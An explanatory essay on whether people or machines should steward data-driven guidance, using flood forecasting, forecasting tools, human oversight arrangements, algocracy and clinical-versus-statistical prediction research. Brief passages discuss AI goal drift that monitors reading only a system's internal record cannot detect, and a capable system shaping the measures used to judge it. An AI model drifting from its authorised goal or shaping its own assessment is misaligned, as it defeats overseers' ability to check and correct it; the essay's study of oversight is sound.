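# Who Should Steward What Advanced Data Analysis Finds: Humans or Machines?

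## What machine guidance is and what it means to steward it

Machine guidance is a forecast, warning, ranking or recommended action that a computer system produces from data. Examples include a flood warning computed from river gauges, a ranking of ships by how likely they are to carry contraband, and an estimate of how a rival firm will respond to a price cut. Governments, companies and public agencies use such guidance to learn about risks and opportunities earlier than their staff could by reading the data themselves. The steward of the guidance is whoever decides which questions to analyze, how to check the findings, who sees them and what to do about them. In principle, the steward could be a person, an institution or another machine.

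People have long been handing parts of data analysis to machines. theory4ida's *Some risks and opportunities of automated data analysis* (2024), a note that followed a workshop at the Turing Institute in Britain, describes how people steadily automated the parts that machines do better, such as calculation, while the human analyst kept the main role in thinking and deciding. The dispute now is about how much more to hand over.

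### From data to action

Consider a river authority that looks after a town on a flood plain. This evening its forecasting system gives a 12% chance that the town will flood tomorrow. The authority is imaginary, but real ones work in much the same way. Seven steps lead from its data to its actions and to what it learns afterwards:

1. Someone picks a question, here whether the town will flood tomorrow.
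2. Gauges, rain measurements and tide records supply the data.
3. A model runs on the data.
4. The run produces a finding, the 12%.
5. A rule or a person turns the finding into a recommendation, such as putting up the temporary flood barriers.
6. Someone decides whether to follow the recommendation.
7. Later, someone compares the forecast and the decision with what happened, and adjusts the model or the rules.

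A person or a machine can handle each of these steps. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) made a similar point about broader steps. In their model, designers can automate information gathering, analysis, the choice of an action and its execution, and the right degree of automation may differ for each. They added that automation changes the work left to people as well as reducing it. For example, an officer who used to read the gauges and now reads a summary of them may be less able to notice a broken gauge.

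"Humans or machines" is therefore several questions, and one institution can answer each differently. The Irish Times' *The most valuable thing we can give people is time* (2026) reports that Dublin began piloting a flood-warning model in November 2026. An engineering firm built the model for the city council from ten years of flood-sensor data, combining river levels, rainfall, tides and information from the national weather service. In trials it gave warnings 13 to 21 hours before floods. Experienced staff review every alert before anyone acts on it, and the council makes all decisions about flood defences and public alerts. Dublin has therefore given the analysis to a machine while leaving the decisions to people. *AI-powered early flood alert system to shield cities in AP* (Srikanth, 2026) describes a platform in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh that gives municipal and emergency agencies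 a 48-hour outlook on heavy rain and up to six hours' warning of flash floods. Giving the guidance to agencies is itself stewardship, because it determines who can use the warning time.

Choosing the question is the easiest step to overlook. *Decision-making with probabilistic flood forecasts* (Dale and Wicks, 2013), a guide for England's Environment Agency, lists several water levels that could serve as a trigger: the river filling its banks, the first property flooding, water reaching critical infrastructure, and water coming over the defences. One evening's forecast might give a 40% chance that the river fills its banks and a 2% chance that water comes over the defences. Whoever defined "flood" for the authority therefore helped determine the 12%.

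### A probability, an alert and a recommended action

The 12% is a probability. Forecasters usually get such a figure by running the model many times from slightly different starting conditions, because nobody knows the exact present state of the weather and the river. If the water rises above the chosen level in 6 of 50 runs, the system reports 12%. The figure is reliable, in Dale and Wicks's sense, if floods follow about 12% of such forecasts over the long term. A dry day tomorrow would not show that the figure was wrong.

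An alert is a message sent when a forecast meets a rule, so the same forecast can produce different alerts under different rules. The European Flood Awareness System (EFAS) sends a formal notification to its partner agencies only if the forecast gives at least a 50% chance that the river will exceed its five-year flood level, which it passes on average once in five years. The flood must also start between two and seven days ahead, in a catchment of more than 1,000 square kilometres. A 12% chance of a flood tomorrow would not trigger a notification. The Flood Forecasting Centre's *Flood Guidance Statement user guide* (2022) sets out the rule for England and Wales, which combines likelihood with impact in a four-by-four grid. If forecasters class the 12% chance as a low likelihood, they rate the risk green when they expect minor impacts, yellow when they expect significant ones and amber when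 they expect severe ones.

A recommended action is a specific step to take. Dale and Wicks list the usual ones, such as putting extra duty officers on standby, opening an incident room, closing a barrier or erecting temporary defences. Each has its own action threshold, the probability above which acting is worth the cost, so a 12% probability may justify opening the incident room but not closing the barrier. In practice, an alert can also recommend an action. The Environment Agency's *Flood alerts and warnings* tells the public in England that a "flood alert" means flooding is possible and they should prepare, while a "flood warning" means flooding is expected and they should act now, for instance by moving to higher ground.

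The decision is a separate step that follows the machine's recommendation. Dale and Wicks show a prototype screen for a tidal barrier, on which the tool displays "take action" and the duty officer then enters the final decision and a justification. Between the two, the screen lists considerations that the calculation leaves out. For example, the officer might decide not to act because residents may have learned to ignore warnings after a run of recent false alarms, or decide to act despite a "no" because a sensitive place flooded recently. An override is a person's decision that departs from the machine's recommendation, and the written reasons let someone check afterwards whether it was wise.

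Better predictions do not automatically lead to better decisions, which are harder to measure. Xinhua's *AI models improve long-term flood forecasting* (2026) describes a team that trained deep-learning models on two decades of rain and river data from a basin in Illinois. Combining the models cut prediction errors by about 38%, and forecasts stayed highly accurate up to 12 weeks ahead. Amir Gandomi, one of the researchers, said the goal is to turn better predictions into better decisions.

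### Guidance about opportunities and risks in 2026

Flood forecasting is a relatively simple case, with plenty of sensors, one hazard and a short list of possible actions. Much of the current interest is in guidance on messier questions, such as what a foreign government will do or where a new technology is heading. *Design sketches* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes three tools for this kind of guidance. According to the piece, basic versions of the first two were already feasible in February 2026.

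With forecasts on demand, a user would type a question in ordinary language and get back probabilities as good as those of a superforecaster, a person with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. Forethought's example is "How good will UK AI be in 2 years?" That question is too vague for an answer to be scored, so the tool would first generate several precise versions and select a few, perhaps with the user's help. For each, it would look up how often similar things have happened, search for other relevant information and produce a probability. It would then explain the results, including how they might differ from what the user had in mind. Forethought considered the systems of the time to be on a par with strong human forecasters, and thought that good enough systems might become almost mandatory to consult.

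The hard part is calibration, meaning that events given a 12% chance should happen about 12% of the time. Forethought found that current language models are unevenly calibrated and often unable to recognise when a question lies outside what they have learned. That matters because past frequencies help least with some of the most important questions. However, forecasting offers clear feedback, because developers can score the answers once questions resolve and train models on them.

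Automated scenario planning would produce conditional forecasts, which estimate what will happen if a given event occurs or someone takes a given action. The user describes a situation and a proposed intervention. The tool identifies the main actors and simulates their choices one step at a time, while a separate "game-master" system determines the results of those choices. The tool repeats the simulation hundreds of times and reports how often each outcome occurred and which moments were decisive. It could also flag unlikely disasters and places where a small change would greatly alter the result, so a run might reveal opportunities as well as risks.

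Checking such a tool is much harder than checking a forecaster. No one can test a scenario about 2030 until 2030. Replaying historical episodes and comparing the output with expert judgement are possible substitutes, but they don't settle whether a scenario reflects real dynamics or is merely coherent. Any bias in the game master would distort everything that follows. If 300 of 400 runs end in a trade war, the user learns how the simulator behaves and perhaps something about the world.

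Forethought's third tool would automate open-source intelligence, the analysis of public information that investigative journalists and some intelligence analysts do by hand. A reader could click on a reported statement or action and get a short account of the likely incentives behind it and what it implies. The tool would combine a database on people and organisations, an engine that analyses each news story against that database, and a summariser. One obstacle is that people often hide the most in the cases where such analysis would be most valuable, and wide use of the tool would give them more reason to be selective about what they reveal. Another is that plausible theories about motives are easy to generate, and public information is sometimes not enough to tell which is right. A tool that presented its guesses too confidently could do harm if many people relied on it.

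All three designs give machines a role in steps that the river authority's system leaves to people. The forecasting tool helps to choose the question, the scenario tool shapes the list of options, and the intelligence tool influences what a reader thinks is going on before any decision comes up. Forethought expects governments, companies and other organisations to be the main users at first, and worries that those who can pay for the most computing will get the best foresight. Its best guess is that the tools would do more good than harm, but it says this judgement is worth revisiting.

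### Formal authority and effective control

In Dublin the council decides, but it may not be in control. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes two kinds of authority in firms and governments. Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision. Real authority, or effective control, is the ability to change the outcome in practice, which takes information, time and skill as well as the right to decide.

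Their model has a superior, who holds the right to decide, and a subordinate, who investigates and recommends. Let *B* be the superior's gain if she gets the option she would prefer with full information. She learns enough to identify it with probability *E*, and the subordinate learns enough to recommend something with probability *e*. The subordinate recommends what suits him best, and *α* is the fraction of *B* that she can expect from his favourite. Before the cost of her own investigation, her expected gain is

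*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e·α·B*

The first term covers cases where she knows enough to choose for herself. The second covers cases where she does not, and it is rational for her to approve whatever the subordinate proposes, because an option she picked blindly could be worse. She keeps formal authority throughout, but the subordinate has effective control in the second set of cases.

In the flood case, the duty officer is the superior and the flood system is the subordinate. If the system always produces a recommendation and the officer has time to examine only one in ten properly, the system's output determines nine outcomes in ten, even though the officer signs all ten. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the factors that shift control to subordinates, and a flood brings both. Their model fits machines imperfectly. A flood system has no career interests, but *α* can still fall below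 one, for example if engineers tuned the system for average accuracy when the authority cares mostly about rare, large floods. Also, an informed subordinate in their model knows the payoffs exactly, whereas a forecasting system can be wrong. The formula therefore describes who is in control better than it describes the losses that result from the arrangement.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give a fuller list of what a human overseer needs. The overseer must be able to make a real difference to the system or its effects, know enough about the situation, be able to choose an action and carry it out, and want to reduce the risk. An overseer who can't make a real difference has only what they call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or an objection that the organisation ignores by default. Knowledge is a matter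 of degree, and overseers can know enough to act while still being ignorant of a good deal. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, turn these conditions into practical questions about whether warning signs reach the overseer in time, whether the overseer notices and understands them, and whether a workable intervention exists. When the answer is no, they warn, an institution may create an illusion of control and leave people responsible for harm they cannot prevent.

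### In the loop and on the loop

Dublin has a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person watches and can step in. The storm barrier that protects Rotterdam works this way. It has two gates, each 210 metres wide. According to *Maeslant Barrier*, a page from Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency that runs it, they close automatically when the predicted water level passes three metres above the Dutch reference level near Rotterdam, or 2.9 metres near Dordrecht. In principle no human needs to intervene, but when flooding is likely a team monitors the process and can take over. Beers and colleagues (2025) explain in a study of the control system that one piece of software decides when to close or open the gates, and a second carries out the decision by running the pumps and other equipment. CGI,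 the company that built the deciding software, reports that the Dutch ministry thought a computer safer because people fail about once in every thousand decisions. This is a supplier's account of its own product, but it offers safety, rather than saving money, as a reason for taking people out of the loop.

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's scale of human–machine interaction, which PetroWiki reproduces in revised form, puts these two arrangements at adjacent levels. At one level, the computer chooses an action and performs it if a human approves. At the next, it performs the action unless a human disapproves. The two levels differ when the human does nothing. No warning goes out if the Dublin officer falls asleep, but the Rotterdam gates close even if the whole team does.

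*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a human over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews overall performance without following individual decisions. The paper describes a typical weakness of each arrangement. People who must approve every case start rubber-stamping when cases come too fast, people who watch the system grow less alert, and people who review totals discover harm to individuals late. According to the paper, humans cannot approve every action of AI agents that plan and act through a long task.

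The labels describe where a person stands in a process, but not how much that person can do there. The EU's data protection supervisor says in a checklist on automated decisions that the effectiveness of human oversight depends heavily on how an organisation designs and carries it out (EDPS, 2026). In *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, Xie and Cullen (2025) object that laws such as the EU's AI Act call for effective oversight without defining it as a capacity that people have to develop.

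### Four views of who should be the steward

One view is that people should keep the final judgement on important decisions, however good the guidance becomes. Another is that machines should decide wherever they have a better record than the people they would replace. A third is that machines should make the predictions and people should set the aims, such as how many false alarms a town should accept to avoid one missed flood. A fourth is that ownership and competition determine who is in control, regardless of any rules about human approval.

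The four camps disagree partly about facts. They differ over how accurate machine guidance is and on which questions, whether human review makes the resulting decisions better or worse, and whether reviewers use their own judgement or give way to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking even when other evidence contradicts it. Evidence alone will not settle who should answer for a decision that goes wrong, or how much weight to give contestability, the ability of a person affected by a decision to learn its grounds and have it reconsidered. A family whose house flooded after the authority saw the 12% figure and left the barrier open will want to put its questions to someone. Cabinets, boards and public agencies have had to divide the work before the argument was settled, and the four views lead to different verdicts on the roles those institutions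 have kept for people.

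## The case for leaving the final judgement to people

People can keep the final judgement in two ways. One is to keep a human in the loop, with a veto over every decision. The other is to control the aims: people decide what a system is for, what risks it may run and when it has to stop, and the machine settles individual cases within those limits. In the flood town, a veto means that a duty officer approves every closure of the barrier. Control of the aims could mean that the council sets the threshold and the barrier closes by itself, as the one at Rotterdam does.

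Many defenders of human judgement favour something like the veto. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (2026), an opinion article, describes a senior bank manager in Kuala Lumpur whom regulators hold responsible for a lending model's decisions. She questions the model, flags suspect outputs and takes responsibility for the corrections, and the article argues that her bank could replace the model more easily than her insight. Those who want to keep people like her in this role differ on how much they should do.

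### Rule by systems that people cannot follow

The best-known argument is about legitimacy, the property that public decisions need if they are to bind people rightfully. The philosopher John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms collect and organise the data behind decisions, and so shape what people in the system can do. The word is meant neutrally, and no computer has to seize power. Nor is his main concern privacy. He worries that people will live under decisions whose basis they cannot understand. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

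1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must let people take part in them and understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algocratic systems limits how far people can do either.
3. Therefore, reliance on such systems threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

The first premise draws on David Estlund's argument against epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. If good outcomes were all that made a government legitimate, and some group knew better than everyone else how to achieve them, that group should rule. Estlund objects that a government must also justify its procedures in terms people can understand. Danaher agrees, although he thinks results matter too. A trial would be unacceptable if it reached accurate verdicts by mistreating witnesses, or if it treated everybody with respect but regularly convicted the innocent.

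For the second premise, Danaher uses the example of Amazon's warehouses. People used to shelve books with books and kitchenware with kitchenware. Amazon's "chaotic storage" software puts each item wherever there is room, and a worker can find it only by following the route the software plots. Everyone understands the purpose, but no one could keep track of the shelves without the software. Danaher expects something similar in public administration, where officials may adopt a system for its speed and accuracy, connect it to others, and end up unable to say why it produced a particular result.

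Danaher thinks it isn't enough for taxpayers to know in general terms that a program picks out those most likely to be evading tax. A state that treats them as moral equals must let them examine and challenge the factors the program uses, though they don't have to follow every line of code. He sees three obstacles to this. Companies and agencies keep many systems secret, machine-learning systems generate rules that even their programmers often can't explain, and each new program is built on top of others, so a result may depend on interactions among many of them.

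The argument applies to public decisions that coerce people, such as tax audits, prison sentences and evacuation orders. A shipping company does not need this kind of legitimacy to let a model choose its routes.

### Whether experts and judges are easier to follow

One objection is that governments already delegate to experts whom neither ministers nor voters can follow. Danaher answers that this deference is a compromise between good results and public participation, and that we should overcome it if we can. He adds that data mining may widen the gap between those who control the analysis and those affected by its results.

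Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that central banks remain accountable because other people can still judge how well they perform. Legislators, with help from staff economists, can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's leaders and replace them. These checks are fairly independent, so legislators can still replace a governor even if the bank explains itself badly. Rost's main subject is a hypothetical authority far more capable than any human institution. Its overseers could not judge how well it was performing, and every check would fail at once because they all depend on that judgement.

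This suggests a different test from Danaher's, in which people may not need to understand how an authority reasons as long as they can judge its record. Rost finds support in the philosopher Joseph Raz, who holds that an authority is legitimate when following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. A flood-warning system could pass this test after several winters of forecasts and floods, but a tool that simulates the politics of 2030 could not pass it today. Rost warns, however, that a sufficiently capable system might shape the measures people use to assess it.

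Rost also separates opacity from incomprehensibility. People face opacity when they lack access to a system's reasoning or the tools to read it, and incomprehensibility when they couldn't follow the reasoning even with full access. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a program that estimates an offender's risk of reoffending. The model was simple, but its developer treated it as a trade secret. The court allowed judges to take the scores into account, with warnings about their limitations, but not to let the scores determine a sentence. Rost takes the case to illustrate Estlund's point that knowing better than others does not by itself give anyone a right to command them. A legislature could still give a machine that right, for example by authorising automatic speeding fines.

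Human reasoning is opaque too. Chomanski (2022) imagines a queen who tries a criminal case, weighs the evidence carefully and accurately explains her reasons. He then imagines a more realistic queen, whose thinking is partly swayed by things unrelated to the evidence. Real judges and officials are more like the second queen, so the people they rule against may not learn the true cause of the decision either. A machine is easier to examine in one respect, because an auditor can run the same case twice with a single fact changed, which is hard to do with a judge who remembers the first hearing.

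Chomanski therefore weakens the first premise. If people can't understand a decision or take an informed part in it, that is a reason to think it less legitimate, but a government may be able to outweigh that reason. He still asks a lot of governments. Suppose a city must consult the public before changing a law, and holds the meeting somewhere people can reach only by helicopter. A system that citizens could understand only after expensive training is open to them in much the same sense. Most people have little reason to pay for that training, and the people most affected by a poverty programme are among the least able to afford it.

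*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) challenges the link between opacity and legitimacy more directly, arguing that opacity undermines a government's legitimacy only because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of obligations to the public. Algorithms do not seem to be bound by those rights and obligations in the way that human rulers are, so people who think rule by algorithm is illegitimate need a different argument.

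Even if Danaher's argument succeeds, it does not by itself justify a human veto. He doubts that human review would solve the problem, because a reviewer can't interpret a system that nobody can, and if specialists can interpret it, citizens have exchanged rule by algorithm for rule by specialists. He also declines to recommend scrapping such systems, since they can find tax evasion that understaffed agencies miss and might, with careful design, be less biased than officials.

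*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes opacity as a "legitimacy defect" and calls for a public framework that gives reasons ordinary people can understand. Such a framework would help a family whose house flooded more than being told that an officer had approved the machine's recommendation. The family could look up the threshold, read why the barrier stayed open and challenge the decision. The legitimacy argument therefore mainly supports giving the public control of the aims and rules, and a way to challenge decisions. It supports a human veto only where the reviewer understands the grounds well enough to explain them to the person affected. A judge may be able to do this when a risk score is one consideration among many.

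### Who sets the aims

Someone has to choose the threshold for acting on a forecast, however good it is. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that when an AI system serves human purposes, people or institutions must keep the authority to set and revise the standards it works to. The paper calls whoever holds this authority the principal, and any point where outside information or judgement enters the system an anchor.

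The technical part of the argument concerns goal drift, which occurs when the goal a system pursues departs from the one the principal authorised. Suppose two runs leave exactly the same internal record, but the system drifted in only one of them. A monitor that reads only the record must classify both runs the same way, so it will be wrong about one. Adding more monitors doesn't help if they all read the same record. Similarly, a reference in a scientific paper can have an author, title, journal and year and look the same whether or not the cited work exists. Only a search outside the paper can show whether it does.

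This shows that some checks need outside information, but not that a person has to supply it. A database can confirm that a paper exists and a gauge can confirm that a river rose. Li and colleagues accept this. In their view instruments and programs can carry a standard and apply it, but its authority must be traceable to people or institutions. They would therefore let machines take over execution, verification and routine decisions, and what people keep depends on the task:

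| Kind of task | Examples | What people keep |
|---|---|---|
| A program can check every output | Checking proofs, reconciling payments | Reviewing the specification and the checking program in advance |
| Sampling can reveal errors | Recommending products, sorting online content | Designing the audits |
| Errors can build up over a long series of actions | Autonomous driving, long-running AI agents | Placing the checks, especially before irreversible steps, and handling exceptions |
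| The goal itself is open | Policy goals, research agendas | Deciding the goal, with AI analysis and advice |
| The rules require an answerable person | Medical sign-off, judicial decisions | The final signature |

For long tasks, they also calculate how far apart the checks can be. Let *p* be the lowest probability that the system gets a step right, provided it got the earlier steps right. Let *τ* be the probability of an error-free stretch between two checks that the principal insists on. The longest permissible stretch is

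*L\** = ⌊ln *τ* / ln *p*⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. If *p* is 0.95 and *τ* is 0.5, a check must come at least every 13 steps. If *p* rises to 0.99, the stretch grows to 68 steps. Their proposal thus asks for fewer checks as the machine improves, whereas a veto in every case asks for the same number however good it becomes.

The conclusion about human authority is hard to dispute, partly because it is modest. The paper covers only systems that serve human purposes and defines the principal as a person or an institution, so the conclusion nearly follows from its definitions. The paper also leaves society to judge whether the principal's standard is legitimate. For example, a government could keep full authority over a forecasting system's purposes while using it to identify future protesters.

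A defender of the veto might answer that people often don't know their aims until a case forces them to choose. A council may have told its system to put lives before property, then find that it can protect either a care home or the substation that powers the hospital, but not both. Whoever makes that choice is setting an aim, and Li and colleagues would leave that to the principal. This is a good reason for the system to call a person when its instructions don't settle the choice, but not a reason to require approval when they do.

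### The man with the broken leg

The strongest argument for a human veto is that people sometimes know facts that are missing from the data. Paul Meehl, an American psychologist who compared statistical prediction with expert judgement in the 1950s, gave the standard example. A man goes to the cinema on the same evening every week, so a formula gives a high probability that he will go tonight. Then someone learns that he has just broken his leg. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, but anyone who knows about his should ignore the formula and predict that he will stay at home.

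Suppose a river authority uses a system to predict floods, and contractors took down a section of flood wall for repairs this afternoon. The system may predict the river level correctly and still badly underestimate the chance that the town will flood, because ten years of gauge readings can't show that the wall has a gap. An officer who drove past the gap on the way to work would know about it.

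A World Economic Forum article offers some evidence that a few overrides can matter a great deal. It cites a study of more than 32,000 scans in which radiologists overrode an AI tool about 2% of the time, or roughly 640 times, and were right in nearly nine out of ten of those cases. The tool alone would have missed hundreds of blood clots. However, the figures cover only the cases where the radiologists and the tool disagreed, so they don't include clots that both missed. The radiologists were also reading the same scans as the tool, so many of the overrides may show that they read the images better, rather than that they had information the tool lacked.

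One reply to Meehl's example is his own warning that experts who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, which helps explain why simple statistical rules have so often beaten them. The other is that machines now take in far more than Meehl's formula could. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), AI forecasters built on large language models read the news much as human forecasters do, but more widely and quickly, and can explain their reasoning. If a local website reports the gap in the wall, such a system might find out before the officer does.

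That leaves the facts that nobody has written down. If the contractor can report the gap and have the forecast redone to account for it, no one needs to approve every forecast. But sometimes nobody will think to report a fact, or realise that it matters, until they see what the machine proposes to do. The only protection then is for a person to look at each case before anything happens, which is a real argument for a veto. It works only if the reviewer has another source of information, because an officer who sees only the system's own screen will not learn about the gap.

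### What people learn by forecasting

In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026), Financial Times columnist Tim Harford argues that the process of making a forecast is often valuable, as well as the number at the end. This argument would hold even if machines were excellent forecasters. Someone who has a language model write an essay misses the thinking that goes into drafting and redrafting it, however good the essay is. Similarly, a scenario-planning exercise can be worthwhile because it gets experts and decision-makers to think through an uncertain future together, whether or not the scenarios are any good.

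His evidence is a study by the psychologists Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Hal Arkes, which found that taking part in forecasting tournaments reduces political polarisation. Harford's *Why good forecasters become better people* (2018) describes how the researchers recruited volunteers for a tournament that ran for many months and randomly assigned them either to make forecasts or to join a control group that made none. One question was whether President Trump would announce in his first 100 days that the United States was pulling out of the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement. By the end, the forecasters held more moderate views on a variety of policies than the control group and were less inclined to assume that the other side was full of extremists. Good Judgment, a forecasting company that Tetlock and Mellers helped found, says that the tournament lasted two years and that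 participants reported their own attitudes.

*Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2018) attributes the moderating effect of tournaments to the way they make people turn stark opinions into probabilities and track their accuracy. "Trump will start a ruinous trade war" becomes a 15% or a 60% chance of a specific event, and the forecaster later finds out what happened. Harford compares this with asking people to explain how a flush toilet works, when they soon discover how little they know. He reports that asking people to explain a policy such as the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, also leads to more moderate political views.

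Random assignment makes this better evidence than a comparison between people who like forecasting and people who don't, but it bears only indirectly on who should steward machine guidance. The study measured political attitudes rather than the quality of anyone's decisions, and Harford points out that centrism is not always a virtue. The control group made no forecasts, so the study can't show whether people who read a machine's forecast closely and challenge it would gain some of the same benefit.

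More importantly, people can benefit from making forecasts even if their forecasts decide nothing. Giving a town worse flood warnings to make its officers more open-minded would be hard to justify. Giving the officers a veto wouldn't help much either, because approving a finished forecast involves little of the thinking that Harford values. His argument gives some support to human control of the aims, since a council that works through possible floods itself may find out what it most wants to protect. Otherwise, it supports having people practise forecasting, which may also slow the loss of the skills they need to challenge a machine.

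Harford concludes only that we should think carefully before handing forecasting over entirely to machines. A river authority could follow that advice with little extra work by having its officers write down their own estimates each evening before they see the system's, then scoring both at the end of the winter.

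## The case for letting machines decide where their record is better

Suppose the river authority scores its officers against the system, and after several winters the system is clearly ahead. Some people would say that the authority should then let the system decide when to close the barrier, because the right to decide should go to whoever has the better record. On this view, an authority that keeps a less accurate officer in charge is accepting more flooded houses or false alarms for the sake of having a person there. They argue that institutions should keep score and act on the result, not that machines are always better.

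This view is much older than modern AI. It comes largely from psychologists who spent decades testing experts against simple formulas.

### Experts against formulas

In 1954 Paul Meehl published a book that compared two ways of making a prediction from a set of facts. In clinical prediction, a person considers the evidence, perhaps discusses it with others, and reaches a judgement. In statistical or mechanical prediction, a fixed procedure such as an equation turns the facts into a prediction, and anyone who follows it gets the same answer. Meehl was comparing ways to combine facts, so a formula can include a person's observation, such as a nurse's note that a patient seems withdrawn.

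*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces the comparison of expert and statistical prediction back to 1928, when the Illinois parole board published a study of 3,000 offenders by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. For each offender, Burgess counted how many of 21 factors, such as age and number of previous offences, were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than Burgess's count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizeable share of cases undecided. Meehl's book covered about 20 such comparisons, and after a later correction to one of them, the statistical method did at least as well as the experts in all of them.

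*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, published in 2000 by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled research dating back to the 1920s. The researchers looked for studies in English that tested at least one human and one mechanical prediction about health or human behaviour, and excluded those that applied the two methods to different people. In every study they kept, the experts had at least as much information as the formula used, and usually more. The 136 studies contained 617 comparisons, so the researchers took the median difference within each study as its result. They counted one method as better only if the difference was large enough to matter, such as a hit rate of 60% against 50%.

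By that standard, the formula was more accurate in 64 studies, the experts were more accurate in 8, and the two were about even in the other 64. On average, the mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate. The eight studies that favored the experts had no obvious feature in common, so they did not suggest a field in which experts do better.

Grove and Meehl would count ties in the formula's favor, because a formula is usually cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. But the expert did about as well or better in 72 of the 136 studies, which could support keeping the expert if there are other reasons to do so. On this evidence, handing a prediction to a formula rarely reduces accuracy, and improves it by a worthwhile amount a little under half the time.

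### Why a simple formula can win

Even a crude formula can be enough. Statisticians normally fit a formula to past cases to find how much weight each fact deserves. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, instead put all the facts on a common scale and gave them equal weight.

One of Dawes's tests concerned graduate students at the University of Oregon, whose professors later rated how well they had done. The admissions committee's judgements had a correlation of 0.19 with those ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A fitted formula that used test scores, grades and the selectivity of each student's college reached 0.38, and the same three facts with equal weights reached 0.48. Dawes could compare the committee's judgements for only 23 of the 111 students, so the 0.19 is uncertain, but he found the same pattern elsewhere. In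 another study, 43 bank loan officers judged which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years and got 74% right on average. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone got 80% right.

Where machines have the better record, the main reason is that a formula weighs the same facts the same way each time. Suppose one applicant has a higher test score and another has better grades. A committee may favor the higher score in the morning and the better grades after lunch, and it can't be right to do both.

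The psychologist Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinical psychologists judge from personality-test scores whether patients were neurotic or psychotic, then built a formula to imitate each psychologist's judgements. In 26 of the 29 cases, the formula predicted the patients' later diagnoses better than the psychologist it imitated. It had no extra information, so its advantage seems to have come from applying the psychologist's own policy consistently. The average correlation rose only from 0.28 to 0.31. Dawes and a colleague then tried random weights, requiring only that each test score count in the right direction. Those formulas averaged 0.30, and a formula with equal weights reached 0.34.

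Exact weights matter so little because most sensible weightings put cases in roughly the same order. If *X* and *Y* are two unrelated facts on the same scale, the scores *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* have a correlation of 0.8, even though the first counts *Y* twice as heavily as *X* and the second does the reverse. The correlation is higher if *X* and *Y* tend to rise together.

Dawes thought experts were useful because they know which facts to look for, and a formula can't work without those facts. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw and rated how severe each case was. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the details they had recorded did. Kuncel (2013) likewise concludes from later reviews that people are good at collecting information but less good at combining it.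 On this view, people still choose and observe the facts when a machine makes the decision.

### Noise and unequal treatment

Inconsistency makes predictions worse and leads to unequal treatment of people. *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is 'Noise.'* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021), an essay drawn from their book *Noise*, distinguishes two kinds of error. A bathroom scale is biased if it reads too high on average, and noisy if it gives a different reading every time you step on it.

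Judges can give very different sentences in the same case. In a 1981 study, 208 federal judges chose sentences for the same 16 cases. The average sentence was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed on the same case by an average of more than three and a half years. In a similar study at a large insurance company, 48 underwriters priced the same risks. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%.

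Sunstein told UChicago News that a system is unfair if people gain or lose depending on who happens to decide and what mood that person is in. This argument also applies to decisions whose accuracy researchers can't measure. No later event shows what the right sentence for a robbery was, so no one can test whether judges or a formula come closer to it. But if two people commit the same crime in the same circumstances, and one gets five years and the other eight and a half, at least one of them has reason to complain.

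The argument favours rules more than it favours machines. Kahneman and colleagues recommend guidelines, structured interviews and averaging several people's independent judgements, which reduce noise but leave the decision to people. A perfectly consistent formula can also be wrong about everyone in a certain group. If every court used it, defendants in that group would have no chance of getting a judge who assessed them more accurately.

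### The bail study

American judges decide millions of times a year whether a defendant should wait for trial in jail or at home. The decision depends on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. In a 2018 study, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues tested whether a machine-learning model would have made these decisions better.

If the model would have released a defendant whom the judge jailed, there is no outcome to score, because nobody knows what he would have done. The researchers partly solved this problem by using the fact that courts had assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers can have the model pick ten more people to jail from the lenient judge's 90, then compare crime among the remaining 80 with crime among the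 strict judge's 80. They know what happened in both groups because everyone in them was released.

That comparison can't show what would happen if the model released people whom even lenient judges jail. The researchers had to estimate those outcomes from similar defendants who went free, but a judge may have seen something in the courtroom that was missing from the file.

In one simulation, the model cut crime by up to 24.7% while jailing the same share of defendants, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. It could make such gains while reducing racial disparities. These gains are large, but they are estimates about past cases, since no court handed over its decisions. The model is now old, but a newer one would face the same gap in the data. In a later paper, Mullainathan, who co-wrote the bail study, links its findings to noise, noting that courts treat similar defendants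 very differently and release many high-risk people while jailing low-risk ones.

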